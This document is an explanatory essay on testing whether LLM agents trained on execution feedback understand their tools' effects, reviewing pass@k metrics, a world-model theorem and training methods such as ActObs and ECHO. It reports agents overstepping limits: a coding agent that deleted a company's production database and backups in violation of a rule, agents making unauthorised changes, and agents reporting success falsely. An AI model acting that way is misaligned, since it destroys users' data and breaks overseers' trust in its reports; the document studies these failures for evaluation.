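# Testing whether agents trained on execution feedback understand what their tools do, separately from how well they complete tasks

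## Why a task score does not by itself show what an agent knows about its tools

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling software tools, such as a command line, a database, a mailbox or a flight-booking service, and reading what they return. Developers usually judge an agent by its task score, the share of tasks that an automatic checker counts as completed, and much of the training aims to raise that score. The score does not by itself show what the model has learned about its tools. An agent may complete a task because it can predict what each call will change, or because it repeats a sequence of calls that worked in training, and a checker that tests only the finished work counts both runs as completed.

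Here, a model knows what a tool does to the extent that its predictions, explanations and choices vary correctly with the tool's real behaviour. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, similarly propose scoring what agents observably do over a whole run, and they leave the philosophical question of understanding open. They hypothesise that agents with the same end score can differ in ways the score does not show, and that these differences predict different failures in use. They ran no experiments to test this, so the evidence has to come from other groups.

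### One step of an agent's work

Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel an order. The agent calls a lookup tool with the customer's email address, and the shop's software returns the order number. The agent then calls a cancellation tool with that number. The software marks the order as cancelled, refunds the card, puts the goods back into stock and returns only the word "cancelled". The agent reads the word and writes to the customer.

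Each request to run a function with given arguments is a tool call, and the text that comes back is an observation. The history consists of the customer's request and every call and observation so far. The environment state is everything the tools can read or change, here the orders, card balances and stock counts, whether or not the agent can see it. Write $s_t$ for the state before a call, $a_t$ for the call and $o_{t+1}$ for the observation that follows. The tools then behave as a function:

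$$(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) = T(s_t, a_t)$$

One such step is called a transition. If a tool behaves randomly, $T$ gives a probability distribution over results. In the example, the refund and the stock count are part of $s_{t+1}$, while $o_{t+1}$ contains only the word "cancelled".

The agent's half of the loop is its policy, a probability distribution over possible calls given the history $h_t$, from which the model draws the next call:

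$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

The policy never receives the state itself. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a simulated house whose text descriptions omit the contents of a closed drawer, although those contents affect what happens next. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also describes the environment through the history, as a distribution over the next observation given the history and the call. That is enough to describe training, but it cannot represent a change that no observation reports, such as a file that silently disappears.

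A world model is whatever lets a model predict what will follow an action. Li and colleagues describe it as the complement of the agent. The agent maps a history to a call, and the world model maps a history plus a call to the next observation and a signal that the task is complete. The world model can be a separate system or be implicit in the policy. A policy can also work without one. For example, a long lookup table of the form "after this text, make that call" would count as a policy, and it could do well on familiar tasks without predicting anything.

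### Two ways of training an agent

Training starts from a base model, the model before the agent training under evaluation. In trajectory fine-tuning, developers record the runs, or trajectories, of a stronger model as it works through many tasks with the tools, and often discard the poor runs. They then train the base model to reproduce the recorded calls by maximising the sum of $\log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ over the recorded steps. A setting called the loss mask determines which tokens of a recording the model must learn to produce, and so whether it is trained to write the tools' replies as well as the calls. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in the usual setup, which is that developers often collect the recordings and measure the score in the same environment, with the same tool names and call formats.

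Reinforcement learning on execution feedback trains the model on its own attempts instead of recordings. The agent uses tools that really run, and an automatic check of the outcome supplies the reward. In a common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model attempts the same task several times, and training makes the attempts that scored above the rest of the group more probable. According to *SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the advantage over fine-tuning is that the model learns from situations its own calls produce, including its mistakes. In the paper's simulated retail service desk, the main reward is 1 only if the final database contains the required changes and the agent's reply gives the customer the required information. Smaller rewards for intermediate calls discourage the model from exploiting the check. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, went from completing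 66.4% of tasks to 74.9%.

In their usual form, neither of these methods requires the model to predict what a call will do. The model can still learn more about the effects of calls, since this helps it choose good ones, but the training rewards the calls themselves.

### What a checker measures

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, the final state of the environment. If an agent ends a run by writing that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Reading the database catches false reports of success, but the checker tests only the conditions that someone thought to write into it.

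Because a model draws its calls at random, the same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Evaluators therefore repeat attempts and report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a task with success probability $p$ on each attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

The stricter pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed, or $p^k$. With $p = 0.75$ and three attempts, pass@3 is about 98% and pass^3 about 42%, so the choice of measure can make one agent look either dependable or erratic. Evaluators do not know $p$. From $n$ recorded attempts with $c$ successes, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, use the standard unbiased estimate:

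$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n all fail. With two successes in ten attempts, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. Che and colleagues treat pass@1 as the reliability of a single attempt and pass@64 as coverage, the range of tasks an agent can solve at all.

Each of these numbers is an average of the checker's verdicts over a set of tasks. It depends only on how the agent acts in the histories that arise in those tasks and on whether the state meets the conditions that the checker tests. An agent can therefore be wrong about any other situation without lowering its score.

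Even within the tested tasks, an agent can score well while making calls its tools cannot validly execute. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replayed agents' calls one by one and marked the first invalid one, for instance a call that used an outdated identifier or skipped a required earlier step. On 200 multi-step tasks from BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, a GPT-5.4 agent that followed its own unchecked plan reached the correct outcome on 94% of tasks. Only 47% of its runs were executable from start to finish, so at least about half of its successful runs included an invalid call.

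### Tool effects, and three abilities that concern them

A tool effect is what a call does in a given state: the observation it returns, the state it changes, or the way it fails. The same cancellation call may succeed on an open order and fail on one that has shipped, so a model that has learned only "this tool cancels orders" is missing part of the effect.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, sort tool effects into four classes. A pure tool computes from its arguments alone, a read tool reads the state, a write tool makes a change that someone can later correct, and a destructive tool makes a change that nobody can undo. They judge whether a tool is destructive by its consequences, so sending an email counts because the recipients have read it, even though the mailbox has only gained a message. They also record whether a tool is idempotent (calling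 it twice leaves the same state as calling it once) and its footprint, the resources it reads and writes. Moving a calendar event is idempotent but creating one is not, so an agent that retries a creation after a slow reply ends up with two events.

Three abilities can each pass for knowledge of such effects.

The simplest test is to choose a call and have the model predict what it will return or change. A high score on this test can still be misleading. In one scenario from *CTE-Bench* (2026), the testers alter a software service and ask the model to predict its responses to 40 calls fixed in advance. A model that predicts the old behaviour every time gets 34 of the 40 right (85%), but it gets all six calls affected by the alteration wrong.

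Explaining a tool means stating what it does and when it fails, without reference to a particular call. A model may recite a tool's documentation correctly but fail to apply it to the current state. Conversely, people can often work a machine without being able to write down its rules.

The ability that matters in practice is predicting the consequences of an action in the middle of a task, without being asked, and adjusting the next call accordingly. In an example from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), two versions of a model met the same error from Postfix, a mail server that was rejecting a recipient. The version with extra training in predicting environment responses worked out that the obvious setting would not help, because Postfix rejects unknown recipients before it consults that setting, and edited the right one. The earlier version predicted that the obvious setting would work.

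Agents can recognise that an action is risky and still take it. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from 2023 to early 2025 on 328 scenarios in three forms. When asked in the abstract whether an action was risky, the models passed more than 98% of the time. When shown the full record of a run containing that action, they recognised the risk in 60% to 88% of cases. When placed in the same run just before the risky step, they acted safely in only 5% to 26%. The rates of safe action probably overstate the gap for ordinary work, because the researchers built the scenarios from runs in which some agent had already done something risky, and a language model judged the results against a strict standard. But these limitations don't easily explain the order of the three results, because all three concern the same actions.

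### Why a score rises

An agent may score higher after training because it knows more about what its tools do, but there are other possible causes. *Qwen-AgentWorld* favours the first explanation for its own model. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the model's accuracy in predicting what the environment would return rose from 69.9% to 78.3%, and its reasoning showed it simulating responses before acting. Prediction and task performance rose together, as this explanation requires, but ruling out the other causes takes training controls.

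A good score may also come from memorised interface patterns. Gu and colleagues call this the interface shortcut: the agent reproduces names and call formats that were frequent in its training recordings instead of choosing tools by what they do. When they renamed the actions in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and changed nothing else, one fine-tuned model's score fell from 61.2 to below 5. Kovalenko and Redchych saw a milder form of this in their small models, which learned to ask for confirmation before destructive calls. The habit was tied to the names of the training tools, and it was much weaker on tools that were not in the training data.

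Scores can also rise through general changes in behaviour that have little to do with any particular tool. The most common is less looping. Untrained agents often repeat a useless call until they run out of steps. In *LiteResearcher* (2026), reinforcement learning on the final answer alone suppressed such loops and cut a search agent's average run from about 30 turns to about 24. Che and colleagues found that in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the share of steps spent in repeated cycles fell from 24.7% to 3.3% after training on correct predictions, and to 1.9% when a coin flip set the reward. Agents can also gain by doing more. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), a language-model judge compared 30 pairs of runs from before and after reinforcement learning and found more tool calls after training in 73% of the pairs and more tool errors in half. On 100 software-repair tasks, 18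 went from fail to pass and one from pass to fail.

The most direct evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who compared the next actions of the base and trained versions of Qwen3-4B in identical situations. The trained version chose the better action in 46.8% of situations in a coding task and 42.8% in a grid game, so it was no better step by step. When the experimenters inserted a mistake just beforehand, it chose the better action in 67.3% and 65.7% of situations, which suggests that much of what training had added was recovery from errors.

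Recovering from an error takes some knowledge of a tool's effects, since the agent has to interpret the error message, but that knowledge can be shallow. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) interprets shorter runs and fewer invalid actions as a sign that the trained agent better understands how its environment works. It also found that both agents met the preconditions of nearly all their actions, and that the trained agent gained by avoiding repeated failures, with no advantage in avoiding a first failure. An agent can avoid repeating a failed call just by reading its own history, whereas avoiding the first failure would require predicting it.

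### Two agents and one file service

Suppose a file service offers a tool that lists a folder and a tool named `move_file`. If a file already exists at the destination, `move_file` replaces it without warning and returns "ok", and the tool's description mentions this. A benchmark sets 100 tasks, each asking the agent to put this month's `report.pdf` in the archive folder. The checker confirms that the new report is there. The archive starts empty in every task, so an agent can pass all 100 without knowing that `move_file` overwrites files.

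Agents A and B both score 90%, each failing ten tasks. Agent A lists the archive before moving the file, and fails when the extra calls use up its step limit. Agent B learned from recordings to call `move_file` straight away, and fails when it mistypes long paths.

| Situation | Agent A | Agent B | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive empty, as in the benchmark | Lists the folder, moves the file | Moves the file | 90% for each |
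| Archive already holds last month's `report.pdf` | Sees the old file, renames it, then moves the new one | Moves the file and destroys the old report | Passes both |
| Service renames `move_file` to `relocate`, same description | Reads the description, calls `relocate` | Calls `move_file`, gets "unknown tool" | Passes A, fails B |

In the middle row, the observation is "ok" whether or not a report has just disappeared, so Agent B cannot detect the loss from its later history. Its skill at recovering from errors doesn't help because it sees no error. The checker also misses the loss. If Agent A had stopped to ask the user what to do with the old report, the checker would have failed it and ranked the more careful agent lower.

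In the last row, the failure produces an explicit error. If Agent B recovers well from errors, it might reread the list of tools, find `relocate` and regain its points without knowing that moving a file can destroy another. A drop in score after a renaming therefore shows that the agent relies on names, but a steady score does not show whether it knows the tool's effect.

Something close to the middle row has happened in practice. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* concerns Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. According to the user, Anuraag Gupta, the agent tried to create a folder, misread the failed command as a success, and then moved files into the nonexistent folder. The moves overwrote all but one of the files.

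### What depends on the difference

Side effects are the most measurable problem that a task score can miss. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), eleven models worked through 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks while a checker compared every change they made with the changes the user had authorised. The models met the user's goal in 89.2% of runs, and 12.8% of those successful runs also contained an unauthorised change. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same goal rate, 87.6% and 88.1%, but made unauthorised changes in 23.9% and 7.5% of runs. Many of the violations came from ambiguous requests, where any change made before a clarifying question counted as unauthorised. On unambiguous tasks, only 4.1% of successful runs contained an unauthorised change. An agent can also make an unauthorised change with a tool it understands. For example, an agent that answers a customer's email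 and also comments on the linked internal ticket may know what a comment does.

Tools also change after an agent is deployed. Companies rename functions and alter formats, and an agent whose score depended on the old patterns can fail at the next release, even if nothing in its earlier results suggested it would. In Gu and colleagues' case studies, fine-tuned agents kept calling the old names after those names had stopped working.

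The remaining reason is that a task score doesn't show why an agent failed, which matters for assigning blame and fixing the problem. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) relates the account of the founder, Jer Crane, that the agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, met a credential mismatch during a routine task and deleted the database and its backups without asking. The company later recovered the data. When asked to explain, the agent described both ignorance of the deletion's effect and disregard for a rule. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* quotes it as saying that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only a staging (test) environment and had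 not read the provider's documentation. It also cited a rule against destructive commands that it had broken.

An agent that doesn't know what a tool does needs better documentation or training on the tool's effects, whereas an agent that knows the effect and goes ahead anyway needs firmer limits, such as a confirmation step it cannot skip. The agent's statement cannot show which of the two applied. Futurism cautioned that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own diagnosis. A model writes such a diagnosis on request, after it can see the damage. Asking the agent to predict the call's effect beforehand would have given much better evidence.

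An agent can fail a task even when the model wrote the correct tool call, because the harness, the software that passes calls from the model to its tools, can alter them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, examined 47,828 shell calls from production sessions of the coding agent Claude Code. Its Bash tool had changed 12.0% of the calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text. Where the change involved backslashes, the wrong action ran with no reported error in 80.7% of cases. Judgments made from the transcripts attributed 95.1% of the failures to the model, although the path between model and program had caused more than half of them. Testing whether an agent misunderstood a tool therefore requires both the call as the model wrote it and the command that finally ran.

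## What training on execution feedback can teach about tool effects

What an agent can be expected to know about its tools depends on the goals it can achieve and on what its training scored. A 2025 theorem shows that an agent that can pursue almost any goal in its environment must have learned how that environment responds. Ordinary agent training aims at a much narrower set of goals and usually doesn't train the model to predict what a tool will return.

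### What the theorem guarantees

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies an idealised environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, where the agent sees the whole state. The probability of each result, given the state and the action, stays the same over time. The agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions.

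The agent receives a goal along with the history and picks one action. A simple goal specifies states or actions that must occur now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals combine into sequences ("A, then B") and alternatives ("A or B"). The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times that of the best possible agent. An agent with $\delta = 0$ is optimal, and $\delta = 1$ guarantees nothing. The proof assumes nothing about the agent's architecture or training.

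Let $p$ be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem states that the agent's policy alone fixes an estimate $\hat p$ with

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} \qquad (n > 1)$$

Agents that handle longer goals, or fail less often, must therefore hold a more accurate model. The error is at most 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.024 at depth 1,001 for $p = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$. If a result is certain or impossible, $p(1-p)$ is zero and so is the error. This matters for software because most calls have a fixed result once the full state is known.

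### Reading a probability from the agent's choices

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a `deploy` tool, called from a clean state, succeeds 70% of the time, and the agent can always get back to the clean state. A tester who doesn't know the 70% gives the agent this goal, for some threshold $m$:

*Either open with `deploy`, then run ten deployments of which at most $m$ succeed; or open with `status`, then run ten deployments of which more than $m$ succeed.*

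The opening call only commits the agent to one branch and is not one of the ten. The agent cannot influence whether a deployment succeeds, so its best policy is to commit to the more likely branch.

| Threshold $m$ | Chance of at most $m$ successes | Chance of more than $m$ | Best opening call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | `status` |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | `status` |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | `deploy` |
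| 8 | 85% | 15% | `deploy` |

The tester raises $m$ and records the value $m^*$ at which the agent switches, here 7. With $N = 10$ trials, the estimate of the tool's reliability is $(m^* - \tfrac12)/N = 0.65$, and the agent never has to state a probability. Each sequence contains $2N+1 = 21$ sub-goals, and at that depth the error bound for an optimal agent is 0.145.

The switch point is less precise for an imperfect agent. With $\delta = 0.5$, the agent may take the worse branch whenever that branch is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could then switch at 6, 7 or 8, which gives estimates from 0.55 to 0.75. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole transition function.

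Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on one randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. Every agent failed some goals completely, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities from the best-trained agents, with a mean error of 0.031 using goals up to depth 600 and 0.066 using goals up to depth 10. For agents trained on only 500 steps, the error stayed above 0.15 at every depth because those agents had little knowledge to recover.

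However, all of these agents learned an explicit transition model and planned with it. The experiment shows that the procedure can extract a world model from an agent that has one, but not that an agent trained only on rewards forms one.

### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only immediate results. To choose the best single call, an agent has to know which call is most likely to produce the desired state, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that an evaluator cannot recover more than this from the agent's choices. In their example, the chance of each result is the same for every action. Any choice is then optimal whether that chance is 1% or 99%, so the evaluator cannot infer the chance from the choices. Even a high score on a benchmark where each task needs one correct call therefore gives little reason to infer that the agent has a world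 model.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an agent has learned a tool's rare effects. Suppose a payment tool charges the customer twice in one call out of 1,000. For an optimal agent at depth 101, the allowed error is 0.0045, more than four times the probability of a double charge, so the agent can satisfy the theorem while treating double charges as impossible.

Real tools also break the result's assumptions. Agents observe only part of the state, and Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent must learn about the hidden parts. Irreversible calls, such as sending an email, violate the requirement that the agent can get from any state to any other, so the result excludes some of the effects that matter most.

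Companies also change their tools, and an agent that handles every goal in the current service may not know how a changed version would behave. Suppose a cancellation always refunds the card and restocks the goods at the same time. An agent can predict both without knowing whether the refund triggers the restocking, which it needs to know only if someone switches the refund off. From this result and earlier work by Richens and Everitt, Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one.

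For agents trained on a narrow set of tasks, the main obstacle is the competence condition. The proof needs only a small set of compound goals, but these are bets like the one on deployments, which ordinary training tasks don't include. Take the agent that moved reports into an archive without checking for older files. A goal that would expose its ignorance could be met either by calling `list_folder` first and then making a move that leaves last month's report intact, or by calling `get_time` first and then making a move that destroys it. An agent that believes moves are harmless would choose the first option and could not succeed. Repeating the test with the two opening calls swapped would rule out a fixed preference for one of them.

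Such goals are a useful source of test items, but failure on them is ambiguous. A language model may misread a convoluted goal, and Richens and colleagues note that an agent with a good world model can still plan badly. They also note that success doesn't show that the agent uses a world model to plan, because the theorem shows only that its policy encodes one.

### What standard training leaves out

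Since there is no guarantee from theory, we next examine the training signal. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training raises the probability of the tokens that count towards the loss. In a recorded agent run, the loss mask marks these tokens with 1 and all others with 0.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes the usual loss mask for agents, which assigns 1 to the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answer, and 0 to the user's request, the system's instructions and everything the tools return. Standard GRPO likewise applies its loss only to the tokens the model wrote.

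The model still reads the observations, since they are part of the history for each later call. It can learn to try a different command after a "permission denied" message, but training never penalizes it for failing to predict that message.

Evaluators should check which tokens a training run actually trained on, because the masking setting can fail silently. Verma reports that the conversation template shipped with Qwen3.5, an open model, lacks the markers that a popular training library uses to find the model's own turns. Turning on "assistant-only" loss then either raises an error or trains on no tokens, in which case the loss curve can still look plausible. With masking off, the model trains on everything, including tool output. Verma recommends decoding one training example and checking which tokens have a mask value of 1.

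### Training on the tools' replies as well

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, tested what happens when developers unmask the observations. Their method, ActObs, changes only the mask. With $\mathcal A$ for the tokens the agent wrote and $\mathcal O$ for the tokens the environment returned, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_\lambda = -\,\frac{\sum_{i\in\mathcal A}\log p(y_i\mid y_{<i}) + \lambda\sum_{i\in\mathcal O}\log p(y_i\mid y_{<i})}{|\mathcal A|+\lambda|\mathcal O|}$$

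Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives standard action-only fine-tuning, and the default, $\lambda = 1$, weights all agent and environment tokens equally. The observation term trains the model to predict the environment's reply from the history and the tool call, as a world model does. It needs no new data because the recordings already contain the replies.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 50,000 terminal trajectories from DeepSeek-V3.2, about 710 million tokens, 45% of them observations. They then ran the same GRPO procedure from each fine-tuned model for 135 steps on 2,392 other terminal tasks, with no observation loss. The main test was Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 89 tasks and 16 attempts at each.

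| Model | 4B, pass@1 | 4B, pass@16 | 8B, pass@1 | 8B, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.2% | 5.6% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| Action-only, after fine-tuning | 4.5% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 24.7% |
| ActObs, after fine-tuning | 4.4% | 18.0% | 7.9% | 22.5% |
| Action-only, after GRPO | 5.6% | 18.0% | 12.3% | 23.6% |
| ActObs, after GRPO | 7.2% | 19.1% | 11.0% | 27.0% |

After fine-tuning, ActObs and the action-only model scored about the same at 4B, and ActObs was slightly behind at 8B. After GRPO, ActObs was ahead at every number of attempts at 4B. At 8B it was behind on single attempts but ahead with four or more. ActObs also transferred to aider-polyglot, a set of 225 code-editing tasks unlike the training tasks. The 4B ActObs model passed 13.9% of single attempts there after GRPO, compared with 9.7% for the action-only model, although it had been slightly behind before GRPO.

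The advantages are modest. The 8B lead at pass@16 is 24 solved tasks to 21, with a standard error of about 1.3 points on each score. Those errors reflect only variation between repeated attempts, not between training runs. The 4B lead on single attempts is clearer, at 1.6 points with standard errors of 0.4.

The prediction results matter more for an evaluator. Zhang and colleagues compared how well each model predicted the terminal's replies in 300 trajectories held out from training. Action-only fine-tuning made the model worse than the base model at predicting most of each reply, even though it more than tripled pass@1 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The ActObs model predicted replies better than the base model. Its largest gain was on the fixed header that opens every reply, which is trivial to learn, but it also improved on error lines and other variable text.

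To explain the loss of prediction, Zhang and colleagues tracked two gradients during fine-tuning, one for the agent's tokens (the action gradient) and one for the environment's (the observation gradient). A gradient gives the direction of weight change that increases a loss fastest. At the start the two pointed in much the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.83, so learning to act also taught prediction. Within 10 to 20 of the 781 training steps, the similarity fell to the level of noise. The gradients were then orthogonal, so a small step that improved the actions no longer improved prediction. By the end of action-only training, the observation gradient was about 41 times as large as the action gradient, because the model had learned the actions but not the environment's replies. Under ActObs the ratio stayed near 0.5.

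Better prediction may not explain the higher scores after GRPO. Zhang and colleagues point out that the ActObs model also kept more variety in its commands, mostly in arguments, flags and paths rather than in the choice of command. On one task, starting a virtual machine, the successful ActObs run raised the memory setting from 128 MB to 512 MB and then to 1,024 MB, where the machine booted. Raising the sampling temperature of the action-only model to match the ActObs model's randomness did not close the gap, so the variety had to be useful. But a model that tries more plausible settings is not necessarily better at predicting what each will do.

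### The controls for ActObs

In the paper's appendix, Zhang and colleagues report several controls, all with the 8B model. In the two most informative, they replaced the observations in the training data. One paired each action with an observation from another trajectory, so the model learned false consequences. The other used logs from unrelated production systems, matched in length and format.

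| Fine-tuning at 8B | pass@1 | pass@4 | GRPO result reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 9.2% | 18.2% | Yes |
| ActObs, real observations | 7.9% | 16.1% | Yes |
| Observations from other trajectories | 3.7% | 9.0% | No |
| Unrelated production logs | 7.9% | 16.9% | No |
| Observations only | 0% | 0% | No |
| Observations for one epoch, then actions for one | 8.3% | 15.9% | Yes |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the correct pairing of action and reply matters, but their results with shuffled observations show only that false pairings do harm. After an error, the model trained on shuffled observations repeated the same command 75.9% of the time, against 51.9% for ActObs, as one would expect if it had learned to disregard replies. Training on unrelated logs worked as well as training on the real observations, so at this stage there is no sign of a benefit from learning the real consequences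 of actions.

ActObs gained its advantage only after GRPO, so the key test is whether shuffled observations or unrelated logs produce the same advantage after GRPO. Zhang and colleagues report neither run, and they gave these two controls four attempts per task instead of 16. The increase in command variety doesn't answer the question either, because it was nearly the same with shuffled observations as with ActObs.

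A second epoch of action-only training changed little, so extra training alone does not explain the improvement. Training on observations first and actions afterwards used the same amount of observation data but gave no advantage after GRPO, with the model solving 21 tasks, the same as the action-only model. Stopping the observation loss after 100 steps lowered pass@8 after GRPO from 23.6% to 19.1%. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 through 0.05 and 0.25 to 1 steadily increased pass@8 after GRPO from 21.0% to 23.6%, while pass@1 fell from 12.3% to 11.0%. The steady increase in pass@8 makes a chance result less likely, and joint training does appear to matter, but it is uncertain what the model gains from it.

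GRPO also improved all three main models in a way unrelated to the mask. Before GRPO, they repeated the same command after 48% to 56% of errors, and afterwards they did so less than 1% of the time.

### The case for masking

There is a serious reason for the standard mask. Verma warns that a model trained to produce tool results learns to invent them. A web agent may write out page contents or a confirmation screen that never existed instead of calling a tool and reading the result. The training loss still falls smoothly, so the developer gets no warning. In many web tasks, recorded runs consist mostly of environment text, which makes the model more likely to imitate it.

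Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) give two further reasons in *RETOOLSQL*. They trained a model to answer questions by querying databases, which returned rows of raw data. First, a model trained on those rows would memorise the contents of particular databases. Second, reinforcement learning adjusts the probability of the model's choices according to reward, but the model didn't choose the rows, so rewarding a successful run would reinforce text it didn't write.

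Not all of these objections apply to ActObs. Its observation loss is ordinary supervised prediction in the fine-tuning stage, so it doesn't distort the later reward-based updates. In its terminal setting, the agent sends a command and the software supplies the reply, so the agent has little chance to invent one. The similar task scores after fine-tuning are also reassuring, though a direct check would count how often each model writes a tool's reply itself when generating freely. The memorisation objection is stronger, but its strength depends on the tool. A "file not found" message reflects a rule that holds on any computer, whereas the rows of a customer table mainly show what one database contained.

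Masked training can still teach an agent to use tools well. Kakkar and colleagues tested their 31-billion-parameter model with and without its database tools. Before reinforcement learning, the tools raised accuracy from 69.69% to 71.71%. Afterwards, they raised it from 70.14% to 73.66%, so most of the benefit of training appeared only when the tools were available. The model had learned when to check a query and how to repair one. Neither skill requires predicting a query's result, since the agent can run the query and look.

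### Adding prediction to reinforcement learning

Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, found a way to train on observations during reinforcement learning without rewarding the model for text it did not choose. Their loss keeps the GRPO term on the agent's tokens and adds a separate prediction term on the terminal's output:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ECHO}} = \mathcal L_{\text{GRPO}}(\mathcal A) + \lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{Env}}(\mathcal O'), \qquad \lambda = 0.05$$

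The set $\mathcal O'$ leaves out the harness's own format warnings, which the model memorised within about 60 steps. The prediction loss is useful because failed runs give GRPO little information. Often fewer than 15% of the 8B model's attempts solved their task, but every attempt contains real replies to commands. The loss needs a small weight, because at $\lambda = 0.2$ training could collapse into runs whose output was easy to predict but useless.

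Shrivastava and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps on 8,770 terminal tasks, both with GRPO alone and with ECHO, which adds the extra term. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, pass@1 for Qwen3-8B was 2.70% with GRPO and 5.17% with ECHO (12 and 23 successes in 445 attempts each). For Qwen3-14B, it was 5.17% and 10.79% (23 and 48 successes). A version of Qwen3-8B that had already learned from about 15,000 expert demonstrations barely gained from the extra term, scoring 7.64% with GRPO and 7.87% with ECHO.

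They then measured prediction on 2,168 trajectories from a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, so that no tested model could benefit from having seen its own runs. GRPO alone had raised Qwen3-8B's pass rate on 100 held-out tasks from 34.2% to 54.9% but barely changed its prediction error. ECHO lowered that error from 0.29 to 0.07 per token on tasks resembling the training set, and from 0.46 to 0.32 on less familiar tasks. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability the model typically gave to the correct token rose from about 75% to 93% on the familiar tasks and from 63% to 73% on the unfamiliar ones.

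Ordinary reinforcement learning thus raised the task score by about 20 points without a matching gain in the model's knowledge of what commands return. This is consistent with the theorem, whose guarantee holds only for agents that reach some minimum success rate on every goal in its set. The GRPO-trained 8B model succeeded in under 3% of attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and never solved most of the tasks.

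However, the prediction error is averaged over all tokens, and much terminal output is routine text. A model can lower the average a good deal by learning formats while still mispredicting the few tokens that depend on the machine's state. Comparing the complete predicted output with the real output is a stricter test.

Zhang and colleagues also ran ECHO on their own fine-tuned models and did not see scores double. Starting from the action-only 8B model, ECHO gave a lower pass@1 than GRPO (9.6% against 12.3%) but a higher pass@16 (25.8% against 23.6%). This fits the small gain that Shrivastava and colleagues found for the model with expert demonstrations. ECHO seems to help most when a model has little experience with terminals, and demonstrations can provide some of the same familiarity.

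The most direct evidence that learning to predict can improve action comes from a run with no reward. Shrivastava and colleagues took their strongest 8B model, removed the GRPO term and trained for up to 100 more steps on prediction alone. The pass rate rose by 3.8 points on held-out tasks of the familiar kind. On three unfamiliar sets, it rose by 10.0 points on Python-scripting tasks and by 5.2 points on a second set, but fell by 3.9 points on the third, which calls for wider system administration. These figures are the best result reached on each set, which biases them upward. For the three unfamiliar sets, the researchers also kept only runs in which every tool call was valid, which mildly selects for good behaviour.

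Shrivastava and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from what the replies show. A Python error usually points to the line that needs changing, whereas a system-administration task often depends on files and processes that the terminal does not display. If so, learning to predict replies improves an agent's choices mainly where the replies reveal the effects that matter. Prediction training also cut the 8B model's timeouts on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 19.8% to 9.0%, and Che and colleagues saw a similar fall in wasted steps when they set the reward by coin flip. Part of the gain could therefore come from more efficient behaviour that does not depend on the content of the predictions.

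## Recording what each tool really does

An evaluator cannot tell from average prediction errors, like those in the ActObs and ECHO experiments, whether an agent knows a particular effect of a tool. That requires a record of what specific calls return and change in specific states. Running the tools is the dependable way to make this record, because their documentation often leaves effects out.

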